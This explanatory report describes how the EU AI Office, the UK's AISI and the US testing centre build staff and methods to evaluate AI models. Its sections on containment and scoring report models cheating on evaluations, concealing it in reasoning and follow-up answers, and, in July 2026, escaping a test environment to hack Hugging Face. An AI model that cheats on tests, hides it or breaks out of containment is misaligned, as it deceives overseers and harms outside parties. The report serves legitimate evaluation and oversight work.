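# How new regulators build the technical capacity to evaluate AI models

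## What a regulator needs before it can judge an AI model

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on the makers of large AI models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to those models and test them. Its unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or 38, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

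The AI Office is an enforcement body, meaning an authority that can compel information and bring about penalties. To find out what a model does, it also needs technical evaluation capacity, which is the ability to design, run, interpret and defend tests of AI models, or to judge tests that others have run. A regulator without this capacity has to rely on what the company says about its model. A legislature can grant the power to test on a fixed date, but the capacity takes longer to build because it requires skilled staff, computing power and access to companies' models.

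### Models, weights and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. During training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on vast amounts of text or other data and adjusting them slightly after each error, until the outputs become useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further.

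The AI Office is mainly concerned with general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The Act classes the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", which covers harm to things such as public security or democratic processes, and requires their makers to evaluate them and assess the dangers.

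An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, testers might give it the tools an attacker would have, set it a series of increasingly difficult practice break-ins, and count how many it completes.

A lawyer can check compliance with some duties under the Act by reading documents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A model's behaviour is harder to check. Its source code shows how the program combines the weights, but nobody can predict the model's answers by reading it. Even the developers have to test the model to find out, so a document about a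 model's behaviour is nearly always a report of someone's test and is subject to that test's limits.

Suppose a company reports that its model completed 4 of 40 practice break-ins. A reader needs to know how many attempts the model had at each exercise. If it has a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, one attempt per exercise will give about 4 successes. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success on a given exercise is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the expected total rises to 26. The score also depends on the tools and prompts that the testers supply, and on the model's safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score near zero because it refused to try the exercises. Someone who gets around the refusals will then find the model far more capable than its score suggests. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.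 A company that does little of it can publish an accurate report that still misleads readers about what the model can do.

### Running, checking and commissioning a test

A regulator can run a test itself, check a test the company ran, or commission one from an outsider. The AI Act provides for all three. Each requires expertise among the regulator's own staff, though in different amounts.

Running a test takes the most technical capacity. Staff have to decide which danger to look for, build or borrow the exercises, set up the computers, draw out the model's ability and score the results. Then they have to judge whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test. The technical work begins before the company gives any access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires a decision demanding access to specify the technical means, tools and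 components that the Commission wants, with a time limit, and allows it to set minimum connection speeds. A lawyer cannot draft such a decision without technical help, and an office that asks for the wrong kind of access may learn very little even if the company complies fully and on time.

In Europe, the regulator ordinarily checks the company's own test. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance where the information it has gathered "is insufficient", or, separately, to investigate systemic risks. Deciding that information is insufficient takes technical judgement, since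 someone has to read a company's evaluation and see what is missing.

The Office followed this order in its first formal step. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers requests for information, with additional questions for the makers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Checking the replies takes fewer hours and much less computing than running new tests, but probably no less skill. A reviewer who has never run an evaluation is unlikely to notice that the company stopped at one attempt per exercise, or to know why that is a concern.

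A small office can commission outsiders to do most of the work of evaluating a model, but it still needs expertise of its own. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, including members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside specialists who advise on enforcement. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his job includes model testing and evaluation. The regulator still has to decide what question the evaluation should answer, choose someone competent who is independent of the company, and judge whether the resulting report is sound. Because the Commission adopts any decision that follows, its own officials must also understand the findings well enough to defend them.

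A few good reviewers may be enough to check a contractor's work, whereas running tests takes a full team. Without such reviewers, a regulator has to trust the contractor instead of the company. Good contractors may also be unavailable. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's unit for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still".

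### The AI Office, AISI and CAISSI

The three public bodies that come up most often in discussions of government testing are the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their technical work overlaps, but they have very different legal positions.

| | AI Office | AISI | CAISSI |
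|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | January 2024 | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Legal status | Part of a European Commission department | Research organisation inside a UK ministry | Centre within a US Commerce Department agency |
| Powers over companies | Can demand information, evaluate models and require changes; the Commission can impose fines | None | None |
| Access to unreleased or closed models | By right, since 2 August 2026, within the scope of the AI Act | By agreement | By agreement |

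The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the AI Office part of the European Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, rather than a separate agency. The Commission planned to staff it with officials the department already had or could redeploy, subject to the annual budget round. The decision also tasked the Office with developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, about two and a half years before it could insist on using them. The Office has other tasks largely unrelated to enforcement, such as speeding up the use of trustworthy AI in the European economy.

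The UK government created the AI Security Institute (AISI) as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. AISI has no regulatory powers. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI systems before their public release and works with their developers on safety.

The American centre has changed its name twice. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it. It took its current name after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence"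 with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. The same centre's tests therefore appear under different names, such as the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and CAISI in spring 2026.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. The list does not include enforcement. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which makes it an awkward partner for an enforcement office in Brussels. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the new tests of hacking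 ability, whose details the White House settled in August 2026, were also voluntary. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a story about doubts over CAISSI's independence, described it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a centre of this kind by statute, under yet another name.

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. CAISI has evaluated two such models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test a closed model, a regulator has to go through the company.

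AISI and CAISSI test models but don't enforce rules, so only part of their experience carries over to the AI Office. What they have learned about building tests, finding staff and preparing computers should transfer fairly well. Their dealings with companies are a less useful guide. Companies let AISI in voluntarily and may refuse next time, which gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms. An adverse finding by the AI Office can lead to a fine or the withdrawal of a product, so the company will have a strong reason to fight it. Under the Commission's procedural rules, the company's outside technical experts can read documents in the Commission's file, and they will presumably look for flaws in the test. AISI and CAISSI have not had to prepare their evaluations for such challenges because they cannot penalise anyone.

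One advantage of voluntary access is that a company may let AISI see a model before the AI Office could require access. This is because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

### Older regulators as a guide

The two institutes have never enforced anything, so older regulators in other fields provide better evidence on how an enforcer acquires expertise. Examples include financial regulators and data protection authorities (DPAs), the national bodies that enforce privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both took on new mandates over firms that had more money than they did and knew far more about their own systems. Both also had to weigh technical evidence to decide, for example, what a piece of software did with personal data or whether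 a bank's risk calculations were sound.

Other regulators already do work that matches what the AI Office now has to do. Data protection authorities have hired technologists so that they can examine websites and apps themselves. Bank supervisors check internal models, which are the statistical models of risk that banks build. A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use such a model to set its capital requirement. UK financial regulators can order a skilled person review, a report by an outside expert that the inspected firm usually pays for.

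The imbalance between regulator and firm is at least as large in AI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office's advertised salaries, at most $120,000, with seven-figure packages at the leading companies. The companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai).

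Christoph prefers another precedent, the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. This is a closer institutional match, since the same Commission has similar powers over some of the same companies. But those platforms' main duties date only from August 2023, and none of the early proceedings produced a fine in the first year, so the record is too short to show whether a regulator can build up expertise and keep it. DPAs and financial regulators have operated long enough for auditors and public inquiries to have examined their failures. Some of the DPAs' problems are less relevant to the Commission. GDPR enforcement is divided among national authorities, which Christoph says has slowed it, whereas the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But the AI Office could easily face the same shortage of resources that critics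 found at some DPAs.

The comparison with bank supervision is weakest on speed. A bank supervisor can spend many months on a risk model and reasonably expect the bank to be using something similar at the end. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, 59 days later. The Commission has to give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, after the testing, analysis and drafting are done. AI evaluators may finish testing a model that its maker has already replaced, so they need tests they can quickly rerun on the next one.

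An AI model can also react to being tested, and older regulators offer less guidance on this problem. A bank may try to please its supervisor, but its risk model calculates the same way whether or not a supervisor is watching. Stan reported that the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face did so to cheat on their own evaluation, and that on the way they exploited a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. CAISSI's research blog has a post on the general problem, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". The closest case from older regulation is probably Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut exhaust gases during it. Engineers had written that trick into the code, where investigators could look for it. A trained model may contain no such code, so evaluators have to go back through the record of what the model did to work out how it got its score.

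## The steps of a model evaluation and what they cost

A testing office takes eight steps to find out whether a model can break into computer networks. It describes the harm it fears, sets a threshold, assembles tasks, elicits the model's ability, runs the tasks repeatedly, scores the results, compares them with human performance and writes a finding. Staff can do much of this before they have the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that the institute designs and approves its experiments, and even drafts the report, before it gets access, because the company may be about to release the model.

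Official guidance covers part of the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It covers choosing existing tests, running them and finding errors in them. It doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) to other documents. An office that tests hacking ability has to deal with all of these. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from January 2026 with a section on analysis and reporting, but a new office will probably still need some staff who have run evaluations before.

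### Scenario, threshold and tasks

Suppose an office worries that an inexperienced criminal could use a model to break into a company's network and steal its customer records. The risk scenario has to specify who the attacker is, what steps the attack involves and where the attacker would get stuck without help. If the scenario is wrong, the office won't learn about the danger, however precise its measurements are. Getting it right takes security specialists who know how real attacks work. AISI notes that it often takes highly sensitive information about attackers too, so the office may need staff with security clearances and secure computers.

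The threshold is the test result at which the office would act. For example, it could be the model completing, without human help, half of the exercises that would take a trained specialist a full day. Setting it requires technical staff, who know what a test can measure, and lawyers and policy officials, who have to decide how much danger is acceptable. AISI aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. An enforcement body has an extra reason to do so, because a company could otherwise argue that officials chose the threshold after seeing the result.

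The office can't test a model on a real company's network, so it needs exercises that stand in for one. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Published exercises are quick to obtain, but a model may have seen the answers in training, and the leading models may all score too highly for the results to distinguish them. To avoid these problems, security specialists can write private exercises, which software engineers then have to host on isolated machines. The exercises need to cover several areas of hacking, because AISI has found that a model's performance varies greatly between them. Someone also has to check that every exercise works. AISI once ran a hacking test that no model could have solved, because its staff had misconfigured it.

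### Elicitation

To draw out a model's full ability, testers rewrite the instructions, provide tools such as a command line, and build a scaffold, which is software that returns the result of each action to the model and lets it continue. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. The post also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model to another. A new team therefore can't rely on written instructions alone, and its researchers need practice on earlier models.

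How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on the scenario. For a scenario involving an inexperienced criminal, AISI suggests prompts that reflect a novice's limited knowledge, perhaps taken from recordings of real novices using a model. Testers should do much more elicitation if the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, because such a group would do so too.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model passes a set of exercises, and then report its score on those same exercises, that score will be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the exercises for adjusting prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final result. An office with 70 exercises would have only 14 to 21 left to report on. An office with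 more exercises can use a smaller share for adjustment, but it will still have to write some that never appear in its results.

Two technical faults can produce a falsely low score at this stage. The model may refuse the exercises, so AISI asks companies for a "helpful-only" version, trained without refusals. The set-up may also be faulty or cut down, which testers can often detect by comparing their early results with the developer's scores.

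AISI's 2024 timetable allowed a few days for automated tests, or one to two weeks including time for staff to check and write up the results. Tests with manual elicitation took one to two weeks, and the most intensive expert testing could take several weeks.

### How many runs are enough

A model may pass an exercise on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each exercise. If the model passes a proportion p of n independent runs, the standard error of that pass rate is √(p(1−p)/n). The measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

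The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, in AISI's hacking tests. The standard error is √(0.141 × 0.859 / 475), or 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11% and 17%. GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 11.4% of its runs. If it had a similar number of runs, these figures don't establish that either model cheats more than the other. A regulator that used them to rank the models would be easy to challenge.

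The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one exercise usually aren't. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 70 exercises and passes 30% of the 350 runs. With n = 350, the standard error is 2.4 points. But if each exercise is either well within the model's ability or well beyond it, all five attempts will have the same outcome, and the office learns no more than it would from 70 runs, for which the standard error is 5.5 points. The right standard error for the model's general hacking ability is somewhere between the two. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate how difficult each task is. An office needs someone who can use such methods, or at least notice when a company has treated 350 related runs as independent.

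For a dangerous ability, the average pass rate may matter less than whether the model can ever succeed, since an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1−(1−p)^k. At a success rate of 5%, a test of five attempts has a 23% chance of producing a success, so it will miss the ability about three times in four. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Some attackers can't retry so freely, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

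When the model never succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, which is misleading. It is better to calculate the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing only failures. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failures, the office can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. After five failures, the approximation is poor and the exact limit is 45%, which is too high to be of much use to the office.

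Even a 1% success rate per attempt may be too high, because an attacker who makes 300 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who want to rule out a danger therefore have to make many more attempts than the attacker would. Suppose the attacker can make 30 attempts and the office wants to be confident that the chance of a break-in is below 10%. The success rate per attempt then has to be below 0.35%, and the testers need about 850 failures in a row to show that.

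### Larger budgets in AISI's hacking tests

The length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the tokens per attempt to control costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, presents evidence that tests with low caps understate what models can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the briefing on 3 July as a warning to developers and policymakers.

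*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the accompanying technical paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), describes the design. AISI gave ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises. Each model made five attempts at each exercise, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, and was told whether it had succeeded. The researchers recorded how many tokens each success took, so they could work out from a single set of long runs how the model would have scored under any smaller cap.

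Models solved about 8% of the exercises only after using 10 million tokens or more in an attempt. All ten models were still improving at 50 million, so even those scores are lower limits. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long an exercise would take a skilled person if the model has an 80% chance of completing it. For the most capable models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's earlier estimates had used the lower cap. With the higher cap, progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper.

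These differences could easily decide a regulatory question. If the law set a threshold of eight hours, the same model would be well below it on one budget and well above it on the other. The cap lowers results most on the hardest exercises, because exercises that take a person longer also tend to take a model more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

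A larger token budget doesn't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. Scores also rose very little on software engineering tests that already had large budgets. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, which is usually possible in hacking.

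The exact figures are less certain than the general finding. AISI had already reported the effect in March 2026, when it acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. The time horizons also come from a fitted statistical curve, and human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Even without exact figures, a regulator can treat a low score under a tight computing cap as weak evidence of safety. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

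### What fits into a week

Long attempts cost less than their length suggests. In AISI's March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60.

In this illustrative calculation, an office has reserved 70 exercises for the final result, and each attempt costs $10. To be cautious, the office plans for every attempt to use the full 50 million tokens. The company limits the office to an assumed 2 million tokens a minute, or 2.88 billion a day.

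| Attempts at each exercise | Total attempts | Cost | Tokens | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | $700 | 3.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 5 | 350 | $3,500 | 17.5 billion | 6.1 |
| 10 | 700 | $7,000 | 35 billion | 12.2 |

In a one-week test window, the office has the money for ten attempts at each exercise but not the time. Five attempts just fit, leaving less than a day for elicitation and for repeating any runs that went wrong. Testing a helpful-only version as well doubles the time. Real tests would be somewhat faster because successful attempts stop early. Even at $60 each, the 350 attempts would cost $21,000, much less than the salaries of the people running them.

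The office also has to choose between testing many exercises and testing one thoroughly. Showing that a model succeeds at a single exercise less than 1% of the time would require 300 attempts, which would cost $3,000 and take 5.2 days, most of the week.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe outside testers who had less than a week for their work. They also warn that rate limits may keep testers who can use only the public version of a model from getting statistically significant results. An enforcement body may be able to demand a higher limit, but its staff have to work out what limit their tests need before they draft the demand.

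Better planning can reduce the time an evaluation takes. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that ends a set of runs once the estimate is precise enough. In trials, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, so the saving on long hacking exercises may be different. The software also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, which is the situation a regulator faces when trying to rule out a rare but serious danger.

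An office can't assume that one evaluation will cost about as much as the last. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a project that spent $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, an average of less than $2 each. But the cost of running an agent on a whole benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude, depending on the tasks, the model and the set-up.

### Scoring and cheating

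Software can score a capture-the-flag exercise by checking whether the model found the hidden text. Open-ended answers, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, are harder to score. AISI has domain experts write a marking scheme, uses another AI model to apply it, and calibrates the marks against those of human experts. If the office skips the calibration, it may not notice that the marking model's scores are too high or too low.

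A pass rate also doesn't show why the model passed or failed, so staff have to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages, which found refusals and faults in tool use. One reviewer spending half an hour on each of the 350 transcripts in the example above would need 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. Software can pick out suspicious transcripts, but staff still have to check a sample of its judgements.

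Some of those passes may not be genuine, because models can cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute had checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when researchers asked them afterwards, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore combines automated monitoring with manual review, which delays its results.

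How evaluators count a model's cheating can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator that saw only one of the three estimates could have reached a very different conclusion.

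Models can also react to being tested, and the International Network points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this awareness. The problem is probably most serious for tests of what a model tends to do, because they are meant to show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

A regulator therefore also needs people who can judge from a transcript whether a success was genuine, and security engineers who can build an environment that the model can't exploit or leave. AISI learned the importance of containment in July 2026, when agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. By October, AISI had changed its test systems' security and said that work remained.

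### Human comparison and the written finding

A pass rate of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. The office can give the same exercises to specialists or novices and compare their scores with the model's. It can also run an uplift study, in which one group works with the model and another has only ordinary tools such as internet search. The uplift study is more relevant to the example of the inexperienced criminal, because the fear is that the model will let a novice do something they couldn't do before.

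Both kinds of comparison call for skills closer to experimental psychology than to computing. The organisers have to decide how much time participants get, what they may look up and how to get them to try hard, because bored participants will make the model look better than it is. The office can test people on the exercises months in advance, but an uplift study needs the new model and can take several weeks, so it won't fit into a one-week window.

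Results from small groups are also imprecise. Suppose 20 novices work with the model and 20 without it, and about half of each group succeeds. The standard error is 11 percentage points for each group's success rate and 16 for the difference between the two rates, so only a gap of more than about 30 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. AISI uses human studies sparingly, to establish what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests.

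The written finding has to give enough detail for a critic to check it, including the model version, the state of its safeguards, the token cap, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the statistical uncertainty. Staff also have to keep the full logs and the exact test code, or they may be unable to repeat the test when the company disputes the finding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires that evaluation results not be a product of faults in the test, that they hold outside test conditions, and that others be able to reproduce them. Companies will presumably expect the AI Office's own tests to meet the same standards.

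A confirmed success is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure supports only a limited claim. For example, if a model fails all 300 attempts at one exercise, with its safeguards off and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. The model could still succeed with a larger token budget or a better scaffold. An office can therefore show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can certify that one is safe, and in 2024 AISI thought the science was too immature for certification.

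## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Anyone who can build a hacking exercise, draw out a model's full ability and read the transcripts critically could probably earn far more at an AI company than in government. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that this pay gap makes testing experts especially hard to recruit, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The AI Office, AISI and CAISI all have this problem, but they have very different budgets and different rules about whom they can hire.

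Public figures for the three bodies don't all cover the same dates or count the same kinds of staff.

| | AI Office | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Under a third of AISI's total (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | Most of a safety unit of about 40 (2026) | More than 100 (October 2026) | Unclear |
| Budget | €46.5 million, period unclear (reported 2025) | £60 million a year from 2026/27, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026), plus a loan |
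| Highest advertised pay | $120,000 (2025) | £145,000, or about $195,000, below senior leaders (May 2026) | Unclear |
| Hiring speed | More than 125 staff about 15 months after opening (autumn 2025) | About 250 staff 21 months after launch (August 2025) | Head of AI safety in post within months of founding (2024) |
| Reported departures | At least two people to AISI (2025) | Chief Scientist, Research Director and full-time Chief Technology Officer (by November 2026) | Two directors (April and July 2026) and other staff |

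### How many people work at the AI Office

Reports in 2026 gave the AI Office's staff as 36, 71 or more than 140, depending on which parts of the Office they counted. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported the highest figure, from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen said over 40 of these staff worked in the Office's AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the Office includes people who work on robotics, innovation policy and uses of AI for the public good, so the Office's total headcount is a poor guide to its enforcement capacity.

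In August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71. If the safety unit still had the 36 people Stan reported in late July, the compliance unit had about 35.

Counts of the safety unit's staff vary slightly. Virkkunen said over 40, the official cited by Soares said 38, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A few vacancies or different treatment of temporary staff could explain the difference. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote on 31 July that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". That matches the official's count of the existing unit, so McNeil may have mistaken current staff for new ones.

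Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units and expected about 40 additional positions during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (September 2026) describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for an increase from 36 people to 160 by 2030, apparently in the safety unit alone.

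Forty people is a small staff for the range of risks the safety unit covers. Politis lists four areas of systemic risk: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harm to fundamental rights, and dangers from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. An equal split would give each area ten people, including managers and those who review companies' documents. A biologist can't easily stand in for a security engineer, so losing two or three specialists could leave the unit unable to run its own tests in one of these areas.

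### Slow hiring in Brussels

In May 2024 the Commission expected the AI Office to have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). When Transformer examined the Office's hiring difficulties in autumn 2025, the Office had a little over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's answer suggests that the Office missed that target too.

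Some of the EU AI Office's most important technical posts took longest to fill. Its safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the Office opened. Applications for Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, but that post was also vacant the following autumn, and Alessandro Abate's appointment became public only in 2026. Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. They also worried that the Commission would consider only its own officials, who they thought were highly unlikely to include a leading AI scientist.

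Transformer's interviews point to several causes. EU pay grades are rigid, and the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, and Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but AI companies offer far more. The posts the Commission advertised in 2026 are also contract posts, which may put people off because they lack the permanent career that attracts many applicants to jobs as EU officials.

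Hiring takes several months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under informal pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

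The nationality rule and the slow procedure may matter as much as pay. AISI can't match company salaries either, yet it grew much faster than the AI Office, and at least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025. They had already shown they were willing to work for a public body. But AISI also had more money, so its faster growth doesn't prove that better procedures would solve the Office's problem.

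Slow hiring also harms an office once it is running, because posts stay empty longer when people leave. Suppose that 15 of the 71 people in the two units leave in a year and that the Commission takes eight months to replace each one. On average, ten posts would be empty at any time.

### AISI as a start-up inside a ministry

AISI belongs to a government ministry but has more freedom than most of the civil service in hiring and pay. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this independence from much of the usual bureaucracy let it act like "great startups within government".

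Staff below senior leadership at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's careers page lists technical salaries as a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is presumably how it pays more than ordinary civil service grades permit. The advertised salaries overstate AISI's pay advantage over the AI Office, because UK income tax and national insurance take nearly 40% of £145,000.

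For technical jobs, AISI asks for a CV and a short statement, sets one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and holds two to four interviews. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, so it can recruit directly from Silicon Valley. Some jobs need security clearance, though. SC clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the higher Developed Vetting usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from California may therefore have to wait two years before working on the most sensitive material about attackers.

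AISI's senior recruits have helped it attract others. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its Chief Scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained why he took his first government job and encouraged other technical people to do the same. Jade Leung, AISI's Chief Technology Officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. AISI can also offer researchers work they can't do at a single company, because it gets models from several developers before release.

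The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service. People may accept a large pay cut more readily if they expect it to be temporary, but AISI then has to keep replacing them.

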